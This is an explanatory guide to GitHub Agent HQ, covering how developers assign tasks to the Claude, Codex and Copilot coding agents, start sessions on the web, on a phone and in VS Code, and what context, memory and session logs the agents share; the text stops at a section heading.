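# Running Claude, Codex and Copilot agents side by side on one repository in GitHub Agent HQ

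## What is Agent HQ, and what changed in February 2026?

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store software and change it together. Agent HQ is GitHub's name for running and managing AI coding agents from several companies on the site and in connected programs, such as GitHub's phone app and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, edits files and runs commands over many steps, and returns a proposed change.

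GitHub announced Agent HQ in October 2025, but support for other companies' agents was mostly promised for later. GitHub delivered part of that support in February 2026, when paying customers became able to give tasks in the same project to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own Copilot agent, or give one task to all three. Developers could already use Claude and Codex on their code through Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tools. Now one Copilot subscription covered all three agents, and their work appeared where teams already review their colleagues' changes.

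### How work moves through GitHub

A repository is a folder that holds a project's files and a record of every change committed to them. Git, the program GitHub is built on, keeps that record.

Suppose a repository holds the code for an online shop, and the checkout page rejects some valid postcodes. Someone opens an issue, a numbered post where people can describe and discuss a bug or a requested change. An issue can have an assignee, the person who is supposed to deal with it. Agent HQ lets developers choose an agent as the assignee.

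The assignee normally leaves the main version of the shop alone and commits her changes to a branch, a parallel line of the project's history. Several people can have branches open at once, and Git tries to combine the results afterwards. When her fix is ready, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her branch into the main one. Its page shows the lines she wants to add and remove. If she wants comments before she has finished, she can open it as a draft pull request, which GitHub won't let anyone merge until somebody marks it as ready.

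Code review happens on that page. Other programmers read the changed lines, comment on particular ones, and approve the change or ask for revisions. Many teams require at least one approval before a merge.

GitHub Actions is a service that runs commands on temporary computers whenever something happens in a repository. Typically, it runs the project's tests each time someone updates a pull request. VentureBeat (2025) reported that agents in Agent HQ also run on Actions, in sandboxed environments with restricted access to everything outside them. A developer can therefore start an agent and switch her own computer off.

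### Model, harness and agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file or run a test on its own. The harness is the software around the model that does these things at the model's request. It sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model might reply with a request to read the file that checks postcodes. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends it all back. The model then requests an edit, then a test run, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. A coding agent is a model and a harness working together on a software task. The same model may behave differently in another harness because it gets different instructions, different tools and a different selection of the project's text.

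Each product name has more than one meaning. "Claude" is both Anthropic's family of models and the agent that runs on them. "Codex" is OpenAI's agent, but the word also appears in model names such as GPT-5.3-Codex. "Copilot" is both GitHub's agent and the subscription that gives customers access to the Claude and Codex agents.

An agent can run more than one model. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that developers starting Claude or Codex on github.com could choose a model for each. By June, according to GitHub's documentation, the Claude agent had five models (Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.7 and two versions of Sonnet) and Codex had three. Both also had an "Auto" setting that let Copilot choose the model.

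One model can also run in several agents. In November, GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot as a model. A developer who picks it for a Copilot session runs an Anthropic model in GitHub's harness, whereas Claude agent sessions in VS Code use Anthropic's own SDK and harness, according to VS Code's documentation. So when someone reports that Claude beat Copilot on a task, the difference could come from the model, the harness or both, and readers can't tell which without knowing what model Copilot was running.

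### The October 2025 announcement

GitHub presented Agent HQ at Universe, its yearly developer conference. In GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025), its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, promised that coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition (the maker of the coding agent Devin) and xAI (the maker of the Grok models) would become available to paid Copilot subscribers "over the coming months". Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said Claude would pick up issues, create branches, commit code and respond to pull requests. Kathy Korevec, a director at Google Labs, said Google's agent Jules would become "a native assignee", so developers could assign it issues as they would to a colleague.

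Customers got less than that in the first week. GitHub released mission control, a common view for assigning work to agents and following it from the web, phone, editor or command line. Subscribers to Copilot Pro+, a plan for individuals, could also try Codex in VS Code Insiders, the test version of the editor. Assigning GitHub issues to Codex was due "later this year", according to Neowin's *GitHub launches Agent HQ* (2025), but became possible in February 2026.

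Daigle said GitHub was hosting rivals to its own product to address fragmentation. Developers had powerful agents, but these were scattered over separate tools, each with its own subscription and each needing the same explanations again. GitHub would leave Git, issues and pull requests as they were and let every agent work through them. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, added a security argument aimed at large companies, which worry about giving an outside agent free access to their code. He told VentureBeat that GitHub had already built restrictions around its own agent and would now extend them to everyone else's. VentureBeat also noted that a general platform may work less smoothly than a specialized tool whose makers designed the interface and the agent together.

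There is also a simpler commercial reason, which GitHub did not state but one of its customers suggested. TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents* quoted Scott Gainous, vice president of engineering at the hiring-software company Hireology. His team had long used Copilot but had recently paused it because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was doing better on the benchmarks they looked at. He said Agent HQ "could very well swing us back." A team like his could now use a Claude agent and still pay GitHub. One customer's account is weak evidence about the market, but it fits the terms of the offer, since every partner's agent was to come through a Copilot subscription.

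Analysts were interested but had some reservations. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy told TechTarget that no one else had GitHub's developer base, which was 180 million that autumn. He also noted that the partners were mostly model makers trying to attract programmers, and wondered what would bring in other kinds of software companies. Katie Norton of the research firm IDC said that few organizations had yet worked out who is accountable for an agent's work or how to measure it.

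### The two steps of February 2026

On February 4, GitHub opened Claude and Codex to subscribers of Copilot Pro+ and Copilot Enterprise, the plan for large organizations. The release was a "public preview", meaning customers can use the feature while GitHub is still changing it. On February 26, GitHub extended the preview to Copilot Business and to Copilot Pro, the cheaper individual plan.

For the postcode bug, a developer on one of these plans could now open the issue, click the assignee field and choose Claude, Codex, Copilot or all three. Each agent would start work by itself and submit a draft pull request. If she wanted changes to Claude's version, she could mention @claude in a comment on it, and the agent would revise its work. She could also start an agent without an issue, from the website, the phone app or VS Code. She needed no further subscription, but each session used one premium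 request, the unit Copilot then charged for agent work. In a company, an administrator had to switch the agents on first.

When the preview launched, GitHub gave a reason for using the agents in Agent HQ rather than each in its own tool. In GitHub's *Pick your agent*, Rodriguez wrote that Agent HQ keeps "context, history, and review attached to your work." Context here means the code, issue and discussion that an agent starts with, which a developer would otherwise paste into a separate program. History is the record of what people and agents have done, and review is the reading and commenting that leads up to a merge. Three weeks later, GitHub went further and said that Claude, Codex and Copilot run on one platform with "shared context, and shared memory."

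The claim about review is stronger than the one about shared memory because it follows almost directly from the design. If an agent delivers its work as a draft pull request, the comments on that work are in the repository, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The claim about shared memory is much bolder, since it suggests that what Claude learns about a project could later help Codex. GitHub did list Copilot Memory, its store of such knowledge, among the things the agents can access. But access doesn't guarantee that an agent writes anything useful to the store or gets anything useful from it, and GitHub published no measurements with either announcement.

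### How things stood at the end of 2026

In June 2026, four months after the launch, GitHub still labeled third-party coding agents as a public preview in its documentation. "Third-party" is GitHub's term for Claude and Codex, though it calls them "partner agents" on some settings pages. It is unclear whether GitHub has since made them generally available.

In February, Rodriguez still listed the other three companies, Google, Cognition and xAI, as partners whose agents GitHub was working to bring in. The June documentation listed models for only two third-party agents, Codex and Claude. So eight months after the original promise, Google's Jules was still not the native assignee that Korevec had described, and the list had no agent from Cognition or xAI. In November, GitHub added Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to Copilot in the same release as Claude Fable 5.2, but both were added as models that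 developers can select, not as agents.

GitHub instead added a different group of partners through agent apps, which it introduced on June 2 (GitHub, 2026). Customers install these apps from the GitHub Marketplace. Once an administrator has enabled one, developers can assign it an issue or mention it in a pull request, as they would with Claude. The first partners, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*, were LaunchDarkly, Bright, Amplitude, Sonar, Endor Labs, Octopus Deploy, Packfiles, PagerDuty and Miro. These companies sell tools for testing, releasing, monitoring and planning software, which partly answers Andersen's question about other kinds of partner.

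GitHub illustrated the idea with a small change to a product's sign-up process that makes inviting teammates optional for new users. Before shipping it, a developer would want to know whether usage data supports the change, whether the outside code it relies on is safe, how to release it gradually, and whether now is a bad time to deploy. The answers are in four separate services, such as Amplitude, Endor Labs, LaunchDarkly and PagerDuty. With agent apps, the developer can get them without leaving GitHub.

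GitHub's documentation, though, describes an agent app as a custom agent for which the partner supplies a prompt, a model, tools and connections to its own systems. The Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own agent that works on GitHub's servers, runs it. These apps therefore extend what Copilot's harness can reach rather than add a competing harness. GitHub said it would open the scheme to any developer over the following months. Cognition or xAI could presumably join that way, but under the June arrangement their apps would run on GitHub's harness, which is fairly different from what the 2025 announcement led people to expect.

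The name "Agent HQ" was no longer in the headlines by the next Universe conference, on October 28, 2026. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) led with Copilot Fusion, which chooses the model or mix of models for each step of a coding task, and reported that agents now start 40% of pull requests. GitHub's own announcements that day used the Copilot name for most things. GitHub (2026) presented projects in the Copilot app, where a developer describes a goal and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs. GitHub may still use "Agent HQ" in places, and it's not clear that anyone decided to retire it.

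Developers could still choose between agents. In VS Code, GitHub (2026) offered a preview feature that runs several models and harnesses on the same task in parallel. But the same release made the Copilot harness the default for new sessions, so a developer who wants a different one has to select it. In *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT interpreted the conference as GitHub building its own agent features deeper into software delivery, partly because it had to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents it had been hosting since February.

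## How do developers start a session and assign work?

A session is one run of an agent on one task, with its own log. Developers can start one on github.com, in the phone app or in VS Code. Depending on where they were started, two sessions labeled "Claude" may run on different computers and leave their results in different places.

In the postcode bug example, a colleague has opened an issue, and the developer wants to assign it to Claude from her phone, watch the work on the web, and finish it in VS Code. The first two steps are easy. The third depends on what she means by "finish", and GitHub has made it much smoother for Copilot than for Claude or Codex.

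### Starting on github.com

Each repository with agents switched on has an Agents tab. According to GitHub's February instructions, developers open the tab, type a request, click the Copilot icon in the text box to choose an agent, and submit. An agents menu in the site's main header leads to the same steps. Since April, developers can also pick the model at this point. If Claude or Codex is missing from the list, the developer or their company's administrator probably hasn't enabled it.

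She can also start from the issue by choosing Claude in its Assignees menu. The agent then begins without a separate prompt, so the issue has to explain the job. This is convenient when the issue is well written, but if it's only one line long, she is better off improving it first or writing a more detailed request in the Agents tab.

Open pull requests also have an Assignees menu, and in February developers could use it to assign any of the three agents, for example to finish a fix that a colleague had abandoned. By June, the only pull request method on GitHub's list of places to start Claude or Codex was mentioning the agent in a comment. GitHub may have removed the menu option or left it off the list.

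The website may have changed since then. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot Chat on the website and phone with the Copilot cloud agent, no earlier than September 28. Everything a user typed to Copilot on github.com would then become an agent session. GitHub didn't mention Claude or Codex in that plan, so it is unclear how they would fit in.

### Starting on a phone

In GitHub Mobile, the developer opens the Agents view from the home screen or from a repository, or taps the + button. She types her request, chooses Claude and submits. For the postcode bug, she could paste a link to the issue and add a sentence or two about what she wants. Claude keeps working if her phone loses its connection.

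Developers can also start a session in the app from a pull request, a changed file, a file in a commit, the report of an Actions run or a message in Copilot Chat (GitHub, 2025). The app fills the prompt box with the relevant link or message. If tests fail overnight, a developer can open the failed run and start a session there without describing where the failure is. GitHub added these entry points in December 2025, before Claude and Codex arrived, but in its February instructions it tells users to choose an agent the same way from every entry point.

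Sessions also became easier to check from a phone. In April, GitHub (2026) added full session logs to the mobile app, along with a button that creates a pull request from a completed session. In July, GitHub (2026) added filters for agent, status and repository, which help someone with many sessions find the one Claude is running on the shop.

In April, GitHub (2026) announced that phone users could ask the Copilot cloud agent to research a codebase, write a plan, or change code on a branch without immediately opening a pull request. Users can still request one in the prompt. GitHub described this option only for its own agent, and its June documentation for Claude and Codex still described the older pattern, in which the agent makes the changes, creates a pull request and requests a review.

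At the office, the developer opens the repository on github.com and finds her session on the Agents tab, where she can follow its log live. If Claude has already opened its draft pull request, she can also open the log with the "View session" button on the pull request page.

### The three session types in VS Code

In February, developers needed VS Code 1.109 or later to use the agents. They opened the Agent Sessions view from the chat icon in the title bar, then chose a session type and an agent. The table combines GitHub's instructions with a comparison from VS Code's *Your Home for Multi-Agent Development* (2026).

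| Session type | Where the agent ran | Where its changes went | Could teammates see it? | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The developer's computer | The project folder she had open | No | Copilot, Claude, Codex |
| Background | The developer's computer | A separate worktree | No | Copilot only |
| Cloud | GitHub's servers | A remote copy, then usually a draft pull request | Yes, through issues and pull requests | Copilot, Claude, Codex |

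A worktree is a second working copy of a repository in its own folder, so an agent can edit files there while the developer works in the original copy. Local sessions had no such separation. They were meant for work in which the developer watches and corrects the agent, while background and cloud sessions were for tasks the agent could do unsupervised.

According to a June VS Code guide, users picked Claude from the Session Type menu to start a local session. To start a hosted one, they picked Cloud in that menu and then Claude in a second menu called Partner Agent. Codex worked the same way.

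Only hosted sessions are fully part of Agent HQ. GitHub runs them, the repository's other developers can see their output, and they need no software from Anthropic or OpenAI on the developer's computer. A local session works directly on the developer's files, and her colleagues see nothing until she commits and pushes her changes. Local Codex required OpenAI's VS Code extension and a Copilot Pro+ subscription. Local Claude needed no extension, because VS Code had built in Anthropic's agent software. GitHub's policies for coding agents cover hosted sessions but not local ones, so a company that has switched Claude off on GitHub may still have developers running it in their editors.

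A local session would be reasonable for the postcode bug if the developer were at her desk and unsure of the cause, but she needs a hosted session if she is on a train.

### Choosing a harness in VS Code now

VS Code has since replaced this arrangement. According to VS Code (2026), its Agent HQ features grew into the Agents window, a separate space for managing sessions across all of a developer's projects. She selects a project there and opens a menu called Session Target, which the editor's Chat view also has. She has to choose before sending her first prompt, and VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* lists these options:

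- **Copilot** is the default and runs GitHub's harness.
- **Claude** runs Anthropic's harness. It is on by default, and the developer can pay through her Copilot subscription or with her own Anthropic key, switching between them during a session.
- **Codex** runs OpenAI's harness, but she has to set it up first. She can install OpenAI's extension or turn on an experimental built-in version, which accepts either Copilot Pro+ or a ChatGPT account, including a free one.
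- **Local** is VS Code's older built-in harness. It is available only in the Chat view, not in the Agents window, and Microsoft will remove it in February 2027.
- **Cloud** runs the Copilot harness on remote computers.

The word "Local" is misleading because the Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses can also run on the developer's machine. Developers now choose separately in the Agents window whether an agent edits their open folder or a worktree. Companies that centrally manage Copilot's settings lose the Claude and Codex options.

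In February, the Cloud entry led to a choice of Copilot, Claude or Codex. By November, according to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*, a Cloud session used the Copilot harness even if the developer selected another company's model. So someone who picks Cloud and then a Claude model isn't using the hosted Claude agent. The November documentation has no Partner Agent menu, though some accounts may still have it because the Cloud options vary with settings and availability. github.com and the phone app look like the safer routes to a hosted Claude session. In the editor, the chat title begins with the harness's name, so developers can check which one they are using.

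### The Copilot desktop app

GitHub introduced a desktop app at Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026, initially as a technical preview. According to GitHub (2026), the app's My Work view gathers sessions, issues, pull requests and scheduled tasks from all of a developer's connected repositories. Developers start a session from a prompt or from an issue in their inbox, and the app creates a worktree for each session and cleans it up afterwards. GitHub added projects in October, but developers could still start a session directly from one repository, which is enough for the postcode bug.

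GitHub hasn't announced the Claude or Codex agents as options in the app. The app runs on the same software as Copilot in the terminal, and developers choose models and tools inside it. So a developer can probably put an Anthropic model on the postcode bug there, but she'd be using Copilot's harness. The app is good for running several Copilot sessions at once, but it isn't suited to comparing the three companies' agents, at least as GitHub has described it so far.

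The command line has a similar gap. At the February launch, GitHub said support for the agents in Copilot CLI, its command-line program, was "coming soon", but GitHub's June list of places to start Claude and Codex didn't include Copilot CLI.

### Continuing a session on another device

GitHub had been working towards portable sessions for about a year. In November 2025, it added an "Open in VS Code" button to the web page of a Copilot session (GitHub, 2025). In May 2026, it let people use a phone or browser to direct a Copilot session on their own computer, including reading its progress, answering its questions, approving actions and stopping it (GitHub, *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available*, 2026).

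The October 2026 release went further by letting developers continue one cloud session across devices. In GitHub's example, a developer starts a session from her phone at a morning meeting, directs it from VS Code at her desk and checks it on github.com at lunch. The conversation carries over, and the session keeps running when she closes her laptop. She can also open it in the desktop app or Copilot CLI. Sessions that began in a direct message on Slack or Microsoft Teams can move to any of these programs. In November, GitHub added a QR code to the desktop app for opening a cloud session on a phone.

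This works because a separate process, which VS Code calls an Agent Host, runs the agent and keeps the conversation. The phone, browser and editor all connect to that process. Sessions on a developer's own machine can use the same design, but the machine has to stay on. *How to continue a GitHub Copilot app session in VS Code* (Cinnamon, 2026) covers a related move, from the desktop app to the editor, with the conversation and code changes intact.

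The example of the phone, desk and browser is close to what the developer with the postcode bug wants, but GitHub wrote it about Copilot. According to VS Code's documentation, Cloud sessions run on the Copilot harness, and the October announcement doesn't extend the feature to the hosted Claude or Codex agents. GitHub could presumably add them later, since an Agent Host can run the Claude and Codex harnesses on a developer's machine.

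There is one partial exception for Claude. In August, GitHub (2026) said VS Code could list and continue recent Copilot or Claude sessions created in other applications. It didn't name the applications or mention Codex. GitHub may well have meant Claude sessions on the same computer, such as those from Anthropic's Claude Code, so we can't conclude that a session from the phone app will open in VS Code.

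If Claude has opened a draft pull request for a bug, a developer can finish the work in VS Code by downloading the branch and opening it there. She can edit the code herself or start a new local Claude session. The new session won't have the earlier conversation, so she should tell it what the bug was and what the first session tried. If she wants the hosted agent to continue instead, she can comment on the pull request. If keeping one continuous conversation matters more to her than using Anthropic's harness, she can assign the bug to Copilot from the start and select a Claude model.

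A developer's choice of harness is hard to reverse mid-session. In the November version of VS Code, developers can transfer a conversation to another harness only from the old Local harness. They can transfer it to Copilot, Claude or the experimental Codex version, but they can't transfer a conversation from any of those three to another harness or to the cloud.

### Writing a task that an agent can use

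A developer in a local session can correct a misunderstanding after a minute. She may not check a hosted session for an hour, so her task description has to include the details she would otherwise clarify along the way. In February, the VS Code team advised sending well-defined work to the cloud and keeping exploratory work local.

Suppose the issue says only "Postcodes are broken at checkout." An agent could read that as a request to loosen the check, rewrite it or remove it. A more usable version would be:

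> The checkout page rejects "SW1A 1AA" but accepts "SW1A1AA". It should accept both. Find the check that rejects the space and make the smallest fix you can. Add a test with both versions. Don't change how we store addresses. Explain in the pull request how to confirm the fix.

The agent can now reproduce the failure and check whether its fix works. The limit on address storage keeps a small repair from turning into a database change. The last sentence is for the reviewer.

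The sample prompts in VS Code's June guide have similar features. In one, the developer asks Codex to find a single failing or missing test near the current change, add the smallest useful one, and explain how to validate it. In another, she asks Claude to inspect the branch and, without editing any files, propose a plan for one small refactor (a change to how code is organized, not to what it does). Asking for a plan first is sensible when she doesn't know that part of the project well, because she loses less time to a bad plan than to a bad pull request.

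It also helps to point the agent to the code. GitHub's *Using Copilot cloud agent in your IDE* recommends selecting the relevant lines in the editor before writing the prompt. On the phone, the prefilled links serve a similar purpose. Guesses about the cause are riskier. If the developer writes that the fault is in the address form when it is on the server, the agent may patch the form and leave the bug in place. It is safer to state the symptom as fact and say that the cause is a guess.

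All of this advice comes from the companies that sell the tools or from common sense. GitHub and Microsoft gave examples of good prompts but no figures on how much a better description improves the result, or on whether Claude, Codex and Copilot need different amounts of detail.

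## What happens during a session, and what do the agents share?

When the developer assigns the postcode issue to Claude, GitHub starts a temporary computer and puts a copy of the shop's code on it. Anthropic's harness runs there until a pull request is ready for review. If she assigns the issue to Codex and Copilot too, each gets its own session. All three start from the same repository and follow much the same rules. But what an agent works out mostly stays in its own session, unless the agent puts it into the code, a commit message or the pull request.

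GitHub has described the details mainly for Copilot, but it says Claude and Codex have the same security protections and limitations as Copilot's agent, so most of those details should apply to them too.

### From assignment to pull request

The temporary computer comes from GitHub Actions and uses Ubuntu Linux by default. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, companies can switch to larger machines, their own machines or Windows, but not to macOS. So an agent can edit an iPhone app's code but can't build the app, because Apple's build tools need a Mac.

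Testing the shop's code requires a machine with the right programming language and libraries. An agent can work out what to install by trial and error, but GitHub warns that this is slow and unreliable, and it may fail altogether if some libraries are private. A team can instead list the installation commands in copilot-setup-steps.yml, and GitHub runs them before the agent starts. If a command fails, GitHub skips the rest and starts the agent anyway. So if an agent never ran the tests, the cause may be an incomplete setup rather than bad judgment. The developer can check this in the session log, which includes the setup steps.

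GitHub wrote those instructions for Copilot, but they also list several extra addresses that companies must allow if they use Codex and restrict their machines' internet access. All of the addresses belong to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. So Codex sessions seem to run on the same kind of machine, and they probably download some of OpenAI's software from npm. GitHub lists no extra addresses for Claude.

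The machines may not have been identical, though. In the feedback thread GitHub opened when it launched the preview in February, one user reported that the agents ran on different machine images, the sets of software that machines start with. This is a single early report, but if it still holds, a test could fail for Codex and pass for Copilot just because Codex's machine lacks a program.

GitHub copies the repository onto the machine after the setup steps, unless those steps have already done so. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works on one branch at a time and can open only one pull request per task. It can't change a second repository in the same run, so if the postcode check is in an address library that the company keeps in another repository, the developer will need to start a separate session there.

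In the simpler case, the agent fixes the check, adds a test for "SW1A 1AA" and runs all the tests, perhaps along with a linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. Then it commits the change and pushes it to GitHub. It has 59 minutes to do this. A team can shorten that limit but can't extend it, and GitHub advises splitting up tasks that would take longer. An hour should be plenty for a postcode bug, but the limit is a constraint when moving the whole shop to a new framework.

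The developer can also stop a session early, which ends the Actions run but keeps any commits the agent has already pushed. Unpushed edits are presumably lost with the machine.

When Claude or Codex finishes, it asks the developer to review its pull request. GitHub scans the new code for security problems before the pull request is final. Copilot also opens a pull request if she started it from an issue, but if she started it from the Agents tab or the phone app, it may just leave its work on a branch. According to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), she can then review the changes and click "Create pull request" when she is happy with them. If she gives all three agents the same prompt from the Agents tab, she could end up with two pull requests and one branch, and mistakenly conclude that Copilot failed. She can avoid this by asking for a pull request in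 the prompt.

### What the session log records

The session log is the best place to find out what an agent did. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes it as a record of Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and check them. The same view shows the session's length and number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. For Claude and Codex, the "View session" button opens a similar overview and activity log.

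If Copilot reports that all tests pass, the developer can open the log to see which test command Copilot ran and its output. If it ran only the new test, she knows to run the others. The commands and their results are better evidence here than the agent's own explanation.

Copilot's commits also contain a link to the log. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and GitHub signs it so that readers can verify where it came from. A programmer who later wonders why the shop accepts postcodes with spaces can trace the changed line to its commit, then follow the link to the session. GitHub documents these links only for Copilot, so a team that relies on them for audits should check whether Claude's and Codex's commits have them too.

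Developers should be careful about what they put in a prompt. By default, anyone with access to the repository can see Copilot's cloud sessions, and users can archive those sessions but can't delete them. If a developer pastes a customer's complaint with a home address into a cloud session, colleagues with access to the repository can read it. Local sessions are private until the developer shares them.

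The developer can redirect a Copilot session while it is running, but not a hosted Claude or Codex session. If Claude starts rewriting the address database, she has to either stop it or let it finish and then ask for changes on the pull request.

### How the three agents differ

GitHub provides the machine but not all of the software that controls the agent, called the harness. GitHub says the Claude agent uses Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, and its *About third-party agents* says Codex uses OpenAI's Codex SDK. An SDK (software development kit) is a set of ready-made parts that other programmers can build on. Copilot runs on GitHub's own harness.

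Claude and Codex also act under their own names. When someone turns on Claude, GitHub installs a GitHub App called "anthropic code agent"; for Codex, the app is "openai code agent". A GitHub App is an identity that lets software act on the site with its own permissions. Administrators can see both apps' actions in the audit log, but the apps don't appear in the account's list of installed apps, so an administrator who checks that list may wrongly conclude that Claude is off.

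Another user in the feedback thread reported the opposite problem, that the agents didn't appear after being enabled. A missed setting could explain this. In February, GitHub told Copilot Business customers to turn the agents on for both the enterprise and the organization, and in April it added that the repository's owner must enable them too. A delay or a bug in a new feature could equally be the cause, and we can't tell from one comment how many people had the same trouble.

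Developers could choose a model for Copilot before they could choose one for Claude or Codex. GitHub gave individual subscribers that choice in December 2025 and companies on February 19, 2026, according to its *Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). Copilot's list already included Anthropic models. On April 14, GitHub added a model menu for Claude, with only Anthropic models, and one for Codex, with only OpenAI models.

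GitHub has since retired many of the models on those lists. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) describes the first retirements, which took place in June. At the end of July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove four Claude models from Copilot on September 1, and in early September GitHub (2026) set October 2 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Agent | Model | April 14 list | June list | Retirement date |
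|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | September 1 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes | September 1, except for individuals on annual plans |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes | September 1 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | September 1 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Yes | October 2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | June 5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Yes | Still listed in August |
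| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Yes | Yes | Still listed in August |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 nano | No | Yes | Still listed in August |

The June list for Claude is out of date because every model on it has passed its retirement date, apart from the exception for Sonnet 4.6. GitHub recommended Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as replacements across Copilot, so the hosted Claude agent probably offers those now, but the only sure way to check is the menu in the Agents tab. The Codex list is a little more recent, since GitHub's *OpenAI Codex* still listed the same three models in August.

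The newest Anthropic models may reach Copilot's agent before they reach the Claude agent. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, it listed ten places to select the model, including Copilot's coding agent but not the separate Claude agent. GitHub may have added the model to the Claude agent without announcing it. If not, a developer would have to choose between Anthropic's latest model in GitHub's harness and an older one in Anthropic's own.

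GitHub says that for both third-party agents, the "Auto" setting picks a model from the agent's own list, subject to the customer's plan and company policies. The choice depends partly on which models are available and on avoiding rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period. Two Claude sessions on Auto might therefore run different models, even on the same task, so it is better to pick the models by hand when comparing agents.

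### Code, issues and pull requests

GitHub's February claim that the agents have "shared context" covered the code and its history, issues and pull requests, repository instructions, and Copilot Memory. The claim is well supported for the code and its history, and for issues and pull requests.

Every agent gets the repository's files and commit history, so one agent can build on another's earlier work. If the team merges Claude's fix on Monday, Codex starts from the corrected code on Tuesday. Agents working at the same time have separate copies, so Codex can't see an edit that Claude made a minute ago on another machine. Once Claude has pushed its branch, Codex could probably fetch it, but it has no particular reason to.

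Copilot reads issues and pull requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside data and tools. By default, it can read issues and past pull requests only in the repository where it is working, but a team can give it wider access. GitHub said in February that Claude and Codex can also read issues and pull requests, but its description of the team's MCP settings covers only Copilot's cloud agent and code review. So if the shop's programmers have connected Copilot to their error-tracking service, Claude may not be able to use that connection.

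Pull requests are probably the most useful way for one agent to learn from another. Suppose Claude discovers that the warehouse software also rejects postcodes with spaces, and notes this in its pull request description. The developer can link to that pull request when she gives Codex a related task next week. In the meantime, her colleagues can read and correct the description.

### Instruction files

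Teams can also store standing instructions in one or more files in the repository, often named AGENTS.md. GitHub describes these instructions as short, plain-language statements about how to build the project and check changes to it. The shop's file might include the command for running the checkout tests and an instruction not to touch the payment code.

GitHub included "repository instructions and policies" among the things that all three agents can access, but access alone doesn't determine how they use them. A harness might add AGENTS.md to the model's instructions at the start of every session, or the agent might have to find and open the file itself, in which case it could easily miss it. Harnesses also look for different file names. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has traditionally used CLAUDE.md.

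One user in the feedback thread thought that Claude followed AGENTS.md better than Copilot did. This is weak evidence, and the difference could have come from the models, the way each harness handled the file, or the particular tasks the user tried.

A team can test whether each agent follows the instructions by adding a rule that is easy to verify, such as which test command to use. It can then give each agent the same small task, without repeating the rule in the prompt, and check the logs to see whether each one ran the right command. If Claude didn't, the team can try copying the instructions to a file with the other name.

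### Copilot Memory

Copilot Memory stores what Copilot has worked out for itself. According to GitHub, it holds facts about a repository, such as its coding conventions and build commands, and individual users' preferences. In the shop, it might hold the fact that two files check postcodes and must stay consistent. That fact is available to everyone who uses Memory in the repository, but a user's preferences apply only to her own work.

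When GitHub (2026) described this memory store in January, it said its biggest concern was memories that were outdated, incorrect or planted by an attacker. Copilot therefore saves each fact about a repository with references to the code that supports it, and checks those references against the current branch before using the fact. If someone has since merged the two postcode files into one, the fact should fail the check. GitHub also deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days.

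Memory can store facts from a pull request that someone closed without merging. If Claude's fix for the bug is chosen over Copilot's, Copilot may still keep a fact about the checkout code from its own attempt, provided the current code supports it.

Memory connects several tools, but GitHub lists only Copilot's cloud agent, Copilot code review and Copilot CLI as using it. The list omits Claude and Codex, which seems to conflict with the February announcement that all three agents had "shared memory". In January, GitHub had written about other agents adopting the system later, so the announcement may have described a plan rather than a working feature. The list may also be incomplete. Based on the current documentation, though, it isn't safe to assume that Codex can use what Claude or Copilot has learned.

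Information may pass indirectly from Claude to Copilot. If Copilot reviews Claude's pull request, it could save a fact it learns about the repository, which Copilot's agent could use in a later session. This wouldn't help Codex, so anything all three agents need to know should go in an instruction file, saved under whatever names their harnesses read.

### Can one agent read another's session?

Agents probably can't normally read each other's session logs or reasoning. GitHub lets people with access to the repository open a session log, but it hasn't described a way for Codex to read Claude's log or reasoning. Any agent that reads the commit history can see the link in a Copilot commit message, but it may not be able to open the linked page.

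Copilot has a search tool for old sessions. A developer can ask Copilot Chat what work she gave to agents last week, or in which session she had to correct the agent several times. The search covers only sessions she started herself in Copilot CLI, Copilot's cloud agent and Copilot code review. GitHub doesn't list Claude or Codex sessions among the search's sources. A colleague's Copilot session won't turn up either, although she can open it from the Agents tab.

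The separation helps when several agents try the same bug, because one agent's wrong guess won't automatically mislead the others, but it makes unfinished work harder to hand over. Suppose Claude removes the spaces from postcodes and its log shows that this breaks the delivery labels. If the developer then gives the bug to Codex, it may well try the same thing. To avoid this, she can add a sentence to the issue before assigning it: "Removing the space breaks the delivery labels, so keep the postcode as the customer typed it."

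## How do developers direct agents in comments and review their work?

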